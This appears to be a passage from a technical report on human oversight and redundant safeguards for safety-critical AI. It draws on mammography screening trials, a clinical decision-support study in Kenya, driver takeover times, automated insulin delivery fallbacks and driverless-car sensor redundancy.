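The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial reduced this independence to save work. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading without AI. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities funded it.

The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they displayed the AI's marks around suspicious areas only at the end of each reading. The radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests. The software failed to score 342 scans, which went to ordinary double reading. This fallback was easy to provide only because the same radiologists were double-reading scans for the other half of the trial.

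The results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
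| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial mainly tested whether it would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, the largest increase considered acceptable. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore stayed within the limit, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

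The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues give some reassurance about this, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive, and the least aggressive kind of early tumour did not become more common.

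MASAI allocated redundancy by risk, assigning a second reader only to the 7.2% of women with a score of 10. That group contained most of the cancers that a reader could find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the AI version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers detected at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers.

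With the older version, roughly one detectable cancer in eight would therefore get a single reader, who would already have seen a reassuring score. One mistake by the AI removes the second radiologist and may make the first less suspicious, so it is a common cause of failure for both readers. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to influence the readers and call this a "beneficial bias". It seems to have been beneficial overall with this AI and these mostly experienced radiologists, who did not always follow the scores. They had instructions to recall women in the top risk group unless the finding was obviously false, but recalled only 38.9% of them. If a new scanner made the scores less accurate, however, the same bias would work against patients.

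How many cancers an arrangement finds depends on more than independence. Hernström and colleagues note that in two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, an AI plus a single reader found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that MASAI's gain may have been larger because it used different software and used it differently. MASAI's radiologists had both the scores and the marks, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

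### An AI that reviews clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses person-first review. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As an officer fills in a patient's record, a program called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red rating. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but doesn't have to change their decision.

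*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda and OpenAI ran the study, and OpenAI funded it. Physicians selected by OpenAI rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the program. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, though two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group who answered a follow-up call did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

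The alerts had little effect at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, and ran AI Consult silently for the comparison group to see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The share started at 35–40% in both groups. Penda then made the program more reliable, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at 40% without it. AI Consult also missed some errors. The physicians found a diagnostic error in about a fifth of the visits where its final rating of the diagnosis was green.

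The randomised trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a health organisation, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but did not help design or analyse the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

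Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% of those without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. A panel of family physicians did judge diagnoses, treatment plans and notes to be better with AI Consult.

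The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice in 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and in 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. Most of the advice was good, so the larger problem here was probably that clinicians did not fully act on it.

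An alert can be most useful when it makes the clinician examine the patient again. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer credited the program with prompting her to listen to an infant's heart, where she heard a sign of a defect that a specialist later confirmed. By listening, she got information that was missing from both her notes and the AI's input.

### When the advice is wrong

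Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on automated advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions said to come from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops overstate how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than no suggestions.

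*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* makes the more useful comparison because it measured the same readers before and after they saw the AI's feedback on X-ray images. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 among students. If the AI were right nine times in ten, average accuracy would rise by about 11.6 points. A hospital that measured only the average would see a clear improvement but miss that its readers had become worse at catching the AI's errors.

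Some published rates of automation bias look low. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). Good advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), written by the model's developers, reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations.

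Both rates include the many cases where the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. As with any checker, a designer has to measure the readers' coverage only on cases where the AI was wrong.

Showing the AI's reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Missing prompts can mislead too, because a reader may assume an unmarked area is safe. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites a study in which incorrect prompts from older detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without help. MASAI's rule of hiding the marks until the end of a reading is a sensible precaution against this, though nobody has tested its effect separately.

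### How quickly drivers take over

A radiologist can take another minute over a scan, but a supervising driver may have only a second or two. At Level 2 of automation, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and has to notice the car's mistakes unprompted. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. At 15 m/s, a car travels about 41 metres in 2.7 seconds, so an average driver could not have taken over the car in the earlier stopping example in time to avoid a van 25 metres ahead. That car needed only 23.3 metres to brake to a halt by itself.

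Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), a simulator study without emergencies, recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than 900 metres in 25.7 seconds. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car has to keep driving safely during that time, so it needs a fail-operational design even with a driver present.

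A Level 3 car can request a takeover only if it detects a problem. It can detect that a sensor has failed or that it is about to leave its operational design domain, but if it misses a pedestrian, it gives the driver no warning. The driver therefore offers little protection against performance insufficiencies.

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to catch such errors, but a reliable AI leaves drivers out of practice, just as it does ward staff. If it makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, someone who drives for an hour a day will go almost three years between mistakes. Simulator experiments fit several takeovers into one session, and participants usually expect them. Drivers on the road are probably slower to take over, and they may grip the wheel before they understand the traffic around them.

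### Testing whether the person is a safeguard

A person protects against the AI's errors only if several conditions hold together, and a developer can measure each of them.

| Condition | What the person needs | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough time to notice, decide and act before harm | The slowest 1% or 5% of responses, compared with how fast the hazard develops |
| Independent information | A view of the case that does not come through the AI | The share of the AI's errors that people catch before and after seeing its answer |
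| Skill | The ability to do the task without the AI | Accuracy in regular sessions without it |
| Authority | The power to overrule the AI, or change their own decision, without penalty | How often people raise a correct objection and how often it changes the outcome |
| Manageable alert rate | Few enough false alarms to take each one seriously | Alerts per shift, the share that are correct and the share that people act on |

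To stop an AI error, a supervisor must be watching when it happens, recognise it and act in time, so the success rates for these three steps multiply. A supervisor who is watching for 95% of the AI's errors, recognises 80% of those and acts in time on 90% of the ones they recognise stops only 68% of all errors. Improving one rate helps little if another is much lower.

Social discomfort can keep clinicians from changing a plan even when they have the authority to do so. Penda first considered running AI Consult only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting it. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the record.

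Keeping alert rates manageable is hard when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and an AI reviewer flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It raises 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so about 85% of its alerts are false. Penda had to relax its threshold for red alerts after too many alerts about missing details in patients' medical histories.

The most direct test is to mix known AI errors into a set of old cases and count how many the readers reject. If they reject 240 of 300, the safeguard's coverage is 80%, with a confidence interval of about 75% to 84%. Real errors are rare, so testers usually have to include them at a higher rate than readers see at work, which probably makes the readers more alert.

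The developer should also compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used an AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but a doctor and the AI together did not automatically do better than the AI alone. A doctor may still catch failures that no test set contains, such as two patients' scans swapped by mistake, but a developer who claims this benefit needs separate evidence for it.

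In diagnosis, a clinic can collect much of this evidence during ordinary work by recording the clinician's answer before showing the AI's. Each case then shows what the clinician decided alone and whether the AI changed that decision for better or worse. This adds reading time and saves less work than showing the AI's answer first, so a busy clinic could do it for a random sample of cases. Drivers have no time to give an answer first, so evidence of how they respond has to come from simulator tests and records of real takeovers.

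## A medical example: automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes can supervise an automated insulin pump during the day but not while asleep, so the pump needs safeguards that work without them. It can stop for a while without doing harm, unlike a car, but one bad sensor can make several of its safeguards fail at once.

### The loop and its hazards

A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends a reading to the dosing algorithm about every five minutes. The algorithm predicts where the patient's glucose is heading and calculates how much insulin the pump should deliver. Part of this insulin is a steady background supply, the basal rate. The rest comes in larger single doses called boluses, which cover meals or bring down high glucose. Most current systems are hybrids, which adjust insulin between meals automatically but rely on the patient to announce meals.

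Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to coma or death within hours or sooner. Too little usually takes longer to do harm. The pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, and a dose keeps working for hours, so a pump that detects an overdose and stops prevents only further doses.

An automated insulin delivery system has to check each dose before delivering it. It also has to limit the total over several hours, because doses that are each acceptable can add up to an overdose. When the right dose is uncertain, the system should give less insulin, but it should not stop delivery for long. It needs an alarm that can wake the patient, and the patient needs another way to inject insulin.

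### What each safeguard relies on

*Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* favours building automated insulin delivery systems from separate modules, so that if one fails the others keep working, and a critical function can be built into more than one module. How much this helps depends on where each module gets its information.

| Safeguard | Information it uses | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
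| Limit on each dose | The proposed dose | Repeated doses that are each within the limit |
| Cap on insulin still active | The pump's record of past doses | Insulin that the pump did not record |
| Suspension on predicted low glucose | The glucose sensor | A sensor that reads too high |
| Supervision of the pump's hardware | Motor movement and pressure | A wrong dose, accurately delivered |
| Return to a preset rate | The age of the last reading | Wrong readings that keep arriving |
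| Alarms and manual treatment | Symptoms and a finger-prick meter | A patient who does not wake up |

Dose limits in current products are simple. For example, Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ+ algorithm gives at most one automatic bolus an hour, according to a company guide reposted by Manuals.plus. Each automatic bolus is 60% of the dose calculated to bring glucose down to 110 mg/dL.

Suspension stops insulin delivery when the algorithm predicts low glucose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists controllers that only suspend and resume delivery as a separate category in its *Product Classification*. The agency cleared Medtronic's version in February 2026 as software with no user interface of its own (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). A manufacturer can therefore develop and verify this controller separately from the main dosing algorithm it checks, but the two are not independent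 if they use the same glucose sensor.

The pump can also fail when the algorithm calculates the correct dose. It holds several days' insulin, so a motor that did not stop could deliver a fatal dose, and the designer has to prevent this under the single-fault rule. A second processor with its own sensor on the motor can cut the power if the motor turns further than the dose requires. A pressure sensor can detect blocked tubing.

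Manual treatment is the last layer. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology* tells users to always be ready to inject insulin another way, and to check with a meter if the sensor's readings do not match how they feel. The meter is the only second source of glucose information in the table, and it works only when someone thinks to use it.

### When sensor readings stop

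A missing reading is easy to detect, and five current systems respond to it differently. The table draws on a comparison by the Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists (ADCES, 2026). The limit of 3 units an hour comes from Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology*.

| System | Time-out | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | 20 minutes | The pump delivers the patient's preset basal rate, up to 3 units an hour |
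| Omnipod 5 | 20 minutes | The pump delivers a basal rate that no longer responds to glucose |
| twiist | 15 minutes | The pump returns to preset basal rates within 30 minutes |
| MiniMed 780G | A countdown to a required meter reading | The pump delivers a fixed "Safe Basal" rate, then enters manual mode if the patient enters no reading |
| iLet | 72 hours on meter readings | The pump stops delivering insulin until the sensor reconnects |

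A twenty-minute time-out allows for about four missed readings. A shorter one would reduce the insulin the algorithm gives based on old data, but it would also trigger the fallback whenever the patient's body briefly blocked the radio signal. Most of these systems resume automation by themselves when readings return.

A preset basal rate is a better fallback than stopping delivery because the patient always needs some insulin. That rate can still be too much if readings stop just as glucose is falling. A copy of an FDA summary at the consultancy Innolitics states that Omnipod 5 gives no more than the preprogrammed basal rate in this fallback mode.

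Tandem's 3-unit limit also reduces the harm from a typing error. If someone entered 8.0 units an hour instead of 0.8, the fallback would deliver 3.0. That is still nearly four times the right rate, so the limit gives the patient more time but does not make the error safe.

The iLet's fallback is the most capable of the five, since it keeps calculating doses from meter readings that the patient enters. It is also the only one that eventually stops delivering insulin. The patient has three days to replace the sensor, which is usually enough, but ADCES calls a backup plan for delivering insulin "vital". A patient who ran out of sensors on a remote trip would need injections within hours of delivery stopping.

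FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2025) for Omnipod 5 describes an algorithm installed on the Pod, the pump that the patient wears. Dosing can therefore continue when the patient's phone has a flat battery.

### When the sensor reads too high

None of these time-outs helps if readings keep arriving but are wrong. Suppose a patient's true glucose is 140 mg/dL, and the sensor sticks at 260. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the basal rate exactly meets the body's background needs. A hypothetical controller gives one correction an hour, equal to 60% of the dose that would bring the reading down to 110:

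0.6 × (260 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.8 units

The designer has added a checker that blocks any dose larger than the full correction. The checker takes its glucose value from the same sensor, so it calculates a limit of 3.0 units and approves the 1.8-unit dose. With the true value, the limit would have been 0.6 units and the checker would have blocked the dose. Suspension on predicted low glucose fails in the same way, because the system never predicts a low from a steady reading of 260.

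Suppose a different checker allows no more than 1.2 units of correction insulin to be active at once. It calculates the active amount from the pump's record of deliveries and ignores the glucose reading. For simplicity, we assume each dose loses its effect at a steady rate over four hours. The table gives the active insulin just after each hourly dose.

| Hours since the sensor stuck | Active insulin, limit based on reading | True glucose | Active insulin, fixed cap | True glucose |
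|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 units | 140 | 1.20 units | 140 |
| 1 | 3.15 units | 118 | 1.20 units | 125 |
| 2 | 4.05 units | 73 | 1.20 units | 106 |
| 3 | 4.50 units | 5 | 1.20 units | 83 |

A glucose level of 5 mg/dL is not survivable. In reality the liver would release some glucose and the patient might wake up and eat, but by then they would already be in serious danger. With the cap, anyone who stops the pump knows that the remaining correction insulin can lower glucose by at most another 60 mg/dL, whereas without it the drop still to come after two hours could be about 200 mg/dL.

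Subtracting active insulin from each new dose, as many bolus calculators do, would limit the overdose but not prevent it. The controller would stop at 3.0 active units, a limit calculated from the false reading, and 3.0 units would in theory lower this patient's glucose from 140 to below zero.

The cap delays dangerously low glucose but does not prevent it. As old insulin wears off, the cap allows new doses, and true glucose falls below 54 mg/dL after about four hours instead of two and a quarter. The system therefore also needs to respond when it has been giving its maximum for a long time. Omnipod 5 sounds an alarm and asks the patient to confirm the sensor's accuracy, but stays in automated mode. MiniMed 780G can switch to its fixed Safe Basal rate. For a patient who sleeps through alarms, the 780G's response looks better in this failure.

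A lower cap would protect for longer but would also slow treatment when glucose really is high. If the reading of 260 had been correct, the first capped dose would have lowered glucose only to 200. The cap in this example covers automatic corrections because a cap on all insulin would have to be high enough to allow mealtime doses.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*, tested a controller on 100 simulated patients, with errors in both the sensor and the pump. The risk of hypoglycaemia was high at first but became low after the researchers added a calculation of active insulin and a method that adapts how strongly the controller responds. The result supports tracking active insulin but does not isolate its effect, because the researchers made both changes together.

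The cap depends on a complete record of insulin doses. Tandem warns users not to inject insulin while using the pump, because the pump cannot account for it. The cap also depends on how long insulin is assumed to act. The 780G has a setting for this, called active insulin time, and the shortest value that ADCES mentions, two hours, gives the most aggressive delivery. If the checker in the example assumed two hours but the insulin worked for four, its cap of 1.2 units would in practice allow about 2.0.

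### Trials of learned controllers

The best-known trial of a learned controller tested a neural network that imitates a conventional controller. Boris Kovatchev's group at the University of Virginia used its existing algorithm, which predicts glucose from a model of the body, to generate about 4.5 million simulated days of dosing, then trained the network to reproduce the doses. In the trial, published in 2024, adults used each controller in a supervised hotel session of just under a day. Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* lists 15 participants.

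*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent 86% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL and 1.9% below 70 with the network, compared with 87% and 1.8% with the original. The network needed 1.4 milliseconds per dose, compared with 8.3 for the original. The "efficiency" in the title of UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) refers to this gain in speed, which makes the network easier to fit on a pump.

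A network that imitates a known algorithm avoids one of the main difficulties in verifying AI, because the original algorithm specifies what the network should output for every input. Engineers can compare the two on as many simulated patients as they like. But the network inherits the original's mistakes, so running both would provide little diversity. Both would respond to a stuck sensor in much the same way, for example.

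Average agreement is not enough for a safety claim. A later and much smaller network from the same university runs a system called AIDANET. In 99% of its commands, the dose differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units. With one command every five minutes, the other 1% would be about three commands a day, and the size of the differences in those commands matters more than the average difference. Reassuringly, no differences occurred when glucose was below 70.

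*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) tested this version on six adults for a week at home, with remote monitoring. Their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 66.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% in a week of their usual care. It was below 70 for 1.6% of the time (23 minutes a day), compared with 0.9% (13 minutes). Six people are too few to tell whether the increase in low glucose is real. There were no serious adverse events, but with only six person-weeks of data, the true rate could still be as high as about 26 per person per year.

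Fully automated systems also have to detect meals that the user doesn't announce. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that detected 83.3% of meals, after 26 minutes on average. However, 16.6% of the meals it reported had not happened. For someone who eats three meals a day, that is about one false meal every two days, and each could prompt an unneeded dose. A cap on active insulin is therefore useful even when the sensor is accurate.

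Researchers have generally kept other protection in place around the learned part:

- In the hotel trial, staff supervised the participants. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the researchers also stressed the need for safety supervision outside the network.
- A trial planned for March 2025 added a learned bolus module to the existing AIDANET controller instead of replacing it. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes supervised sessions for its 16 participants before they used the module at home with remote monitoring.
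- PEPPER, an adaptive bolus calculator, kept dose limits and suspension on predicted low glucose. The limits constrained a median of 5% of its recommendations, so they were in regular use.
- In an exercise-aware system by Jacobs and colleagues, the suspension layer was itself a neural network. Both groups in the trial had it, so the trial cannot show how much it helped.

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, have more freedom than those that learn by imitation, so their designers add limits. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines such a controller with conventional predictive control. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) use one mechanism to guide the controller's choices and another to correct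 them afterwards. Either kind of limit has the same weakness as the checker in the worked example if it uses the controller's own glucose reading.

Rodrigues and colleagues found no increase in severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis across seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin treatment, but most of the trials were small and short. A registry entry on Tundra Space lists a larger AIDANET study with 40 participants and a completion date of July 2026. In that study, participants avoid announcing meals for four weeks and announce all of them for another four.

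### The US rule and two recalls

The FDA created its category for these controllers in December 2019, when it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the requirements. "Interoperable" means that the controller can work with approved sensors and pumps from other manufacturers. Among other things, a manufacturer has to:

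- show that treatment stays safe when communication with a connected device fails, and when it returns;
- ensure that the controller operates safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds;
- specify the performance that the controller needs from sensors and pumps;
- record commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections;
- agree with the other manufacturers who investigates complaints and reports harm.

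The rule does not require a second glucose sensor or a cap on active insulin. Its requirement about data outside the bounds would not catch the stuck sensor either, since 260 mg/dL is an ordinary reading for someone with diabetes. The FDA relies instead on the quality of the sensor, which must normally meet a separate rule for glucose monitors. That makes false readings rarer, but the manufacturer still has to decide how the controller responds to them.

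When a sensor, a controller and a pump come from three companies, each company could blame the others for an overdose. An event log that contains the sensor's reading, the controller's command and the pump's confirmation can establish which part failed.

Two recalls involved parts outside the dosing algorithm. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that repeatedly crashed and restarted. The repeated connections drained the pump's battery, which could shut the pump down early. The app was a convenience, but the dosing algorithm, the preset basal rate and the pump's alarms all needed that battery. An independence analysis would have had to include the app to show that it could disable all three.

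In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low. An automated system that receives such readings withholds insulin that the patient needs. Too little insulin usually causes harm more slowly than too much, but the harm can still be serious, and Abbott reported seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with the fault. According to ADCES, four of the five systems in the time-out table can use the Libre 3 Plus. A patient who switches to a competitor's pump may therefore still be exposed to the same sensor fault.

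### When treatment cannot pause

A preset basal rate works as a fallback because a patient's background need for insulin changes fairly slowly. A closed-loop anaesthesia system, which adjusts a drug to keep a patient unconscious, leaves much less time to correct a fault. If it stops, the patient may begin to wake during surgery within minutes, and if it gives too much, blood pressure and breathing can fail just as quickly. Withholding the drug is therefore not a safe fallback when the correct dose is in doubt, and a fixed rate is suitable only until the surgery or the patient's condition changes.

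Such a system needs a backup with its own pump, power supply and drug that can continue the infusion at once, and an anaesthetist in the room who can take over. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* similarly says that intensive care staff using autonomous infusion pumps should have a manual override and enough practice to use it. A ventilator also needs a hot standby because an interruption can quickly harm the patient, whereas someone whose insulin pump fails usually has time to switch to a syringe.

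## A vehicle example: the driverless car

Like a ventilator, a driverless car has to keep working after something breaks. Suppose a Level 4 robotaxi carries passengers through a city at up to 15 m/s. After any single failure, it still needs power, steering, brakes, a computer and enough perception to reach a place where it can stop. It doesn't have to finish the trip, so some of its backups can do less than the parts they replace. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (Vyas and Xu, 2024) mentions a degraded mode that loses 50% of the system's performance, but losing half the braking and losing half the steering have very different consequences.

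### A backup for each layer

Waymo (2020) published a list of the backups in its cars. The last two columns of the table show which kind of backup would suit the robotaxi and why.

| Layer | Backup on Waymo's list | Suitable kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A second independent source | Reduced | It only has to last until the car has stopped |
| Steering | A second motor drive with its own controller and power supply | Identical | Either one must be able to hold the car in a bend |
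| Braking | A full second system | Diverse, possibly weaker | One flaw must not disable both |
| Control messages | A duplicate data bus | Identical | Cables and connectors mostly fail at random |
| Position and motion | A second inertial unit; the two cross-check each other | Identical, plus another source | Two units that disagree cannot show which is wrong |
| Computing | A second computer that brings the car to a safe stop | Reduced and diverse | Simpler software can avoid the main software's flaws |
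| Obstacle detection | Independent collision-avoidance systems that slow or stop the car | Reduced and diverse | They only have to find what is in the way |

The steering backup has to be running already when the main motor fails. Suppose the motor fails as the car enters a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 15 m/s, and the wheels stay pointing straight ahead. After half a second the car is 28 centimetres off its line. After one second it is 1.1 metres off, which may put it in the next lane.

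A weaker second brake is acceptable if the car allows for the reduced braking. At 3 m/s² instead of 6, the car needs 42 metres to stop from 15 m/s, not 23.3. If it can confirm only the next 25 metres of road, it has to slow to about 11 m/s to be able to stop within that distance. There is also good reason to end the trip, even though the car still drives normally, because the backup is now the only brake. If it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance of losing it on a two-minute drive to the kerb is about 3 in 10 million, compared with 1 in 100,000 if the car carries on for an hour.

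The backup power source can be small. If the steering, brakes, sensors and one computer together draw 2 kilowatts, two minutes of driving uses about 67 watt-hours. The wiring needs more thought than the battery. If a short circuit on one side can drain the other, the two steering drives are not independent, and the designer cannot split an ASIL D requirement between them. The forward sensors also have to be divided between the two sources. Otherwise one blown fuse could leave a working computer with no forward sensor data.

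Waymo appears to have changed how its cars use their second computer. In 2020 it ran in the background, ready to stop the car. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes two computers that normally work as one unit, either of which takes over if the other develops a fault. How much capability the car then loses depends on how the two divide the work, which Waymo does not explain. If each were 60% busy with different tasks, doing all of them would take 120% of the remaining computer's capacity, so it would have to drop some.

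The same computer contains a custom chip that processes and combines raw data from the lidar, radar and cameras. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026) reports that two of these chips supply much of the computing power. If data from all the sensors passed through one chip, its failure would leave the car unable to detect its surroundings, however many kinds of sensor it carried. Putting one chip in each computer would avoid this, but Waymo has not described the layout.

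Two computers that run the same software protect only against hardware faults. Fox News contrasts this kind of backup with a recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles, after some of the company's robotaxis entered closed construction zones on freeways. The computers in those robotaxis may all have been working properly. The reliability models in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) have a similar limit, because they specify how many of a car's camera, radar and lidar must be operational, and an operational camera may not detect a person in fog.

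### Three ways to arrange perception

The companies differ most in how they guard against perception errors. Waymo combines 13 cameras with lidar and radar. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, splits the sensors into two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. Each channel has to build its own complete model of the scene. According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company ran two separate development fleets, one on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone, to ensure each channel could drive without the other. In the finished car, the camera channel is the main system and the radar and lidar channel is the safety backup.

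Tesla relies on cameras. In 2019 it presented its own driving computer, which had two identical chips on separate power supplies. Each chip worked out a plan from the camera images, and the computer compared the two plans before acting. This protects well against a broken chip but not against a misread image.

| Design | Where the sensors come together | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | In one network, followed by a check of the planned path | A flaw in that network, if the check relies on its output |
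| Mobileye | After each channel has built its own model | Whatever both channels miss; signals that only cameras can read |
| Tesla | In one network that takes camera images | Darkness, glare or fog that affects every camera facing the same way |

Mobileye aims for both channels to detect everything, but neither radar nor lidar can see the colour of a traffic light. For such tasks, any redundancy has to come from within the camera channel. Mobileye uses different algorithms there for critical functions. For example, one finds vehicles by recognising their appearance and another by comparing the views of several cameras, although glare would still affect both.

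### Mobileye's decision rule

When two channels disagree, the car needs a rule for deciding between them. Braking whenever any of three sensors signals for it would catch the most hazards but also triple the rate of needless braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond*. A majority vote avoids this problem for yes-or-no decisions, but it does not work for questions such as where the lane runs, because three systems can give three different answers.

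Mobileye's alternative, called primary–guardian–fallback, has four steps.

1. The primary system proposes an answer, such as the position of the lane.
2. The fallback system works out its own answer.
3. The guardian judges whether the primary's answer is valid, without proposing one.
4. If the guardian accepts the primary's answer, the car uses it. If not, the car uses the fallback's.

Mobileye illustrates the rule with braking, where the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar. The lidar's output must match one of the other two because there are only two possible answers, so for a yes-or-no decision the rule is the same as 2-of-3 voting.

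It tolerates any single error:

| What is wrong | What the guardian does | What the car uses |
|---|---|---|
| The primary | Rejects the primary's answer | The fallback's correct answer |
| The guardian | Rejects a correct answer | The fallback's correct answer |
| The fallback | Accepts the primary's answer | The primary's correct answer |

The combination can fail if any two of the three systems err together. If their errors are independent, the earlier 2-of-3 formula applies. With each system wrong once in 1,000 cases, the car then uses a wrong answer about 3 times in a million. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state as a theorem that if the systems fail independently, each with probability at most ε, the combination fails with a probability of order ε².

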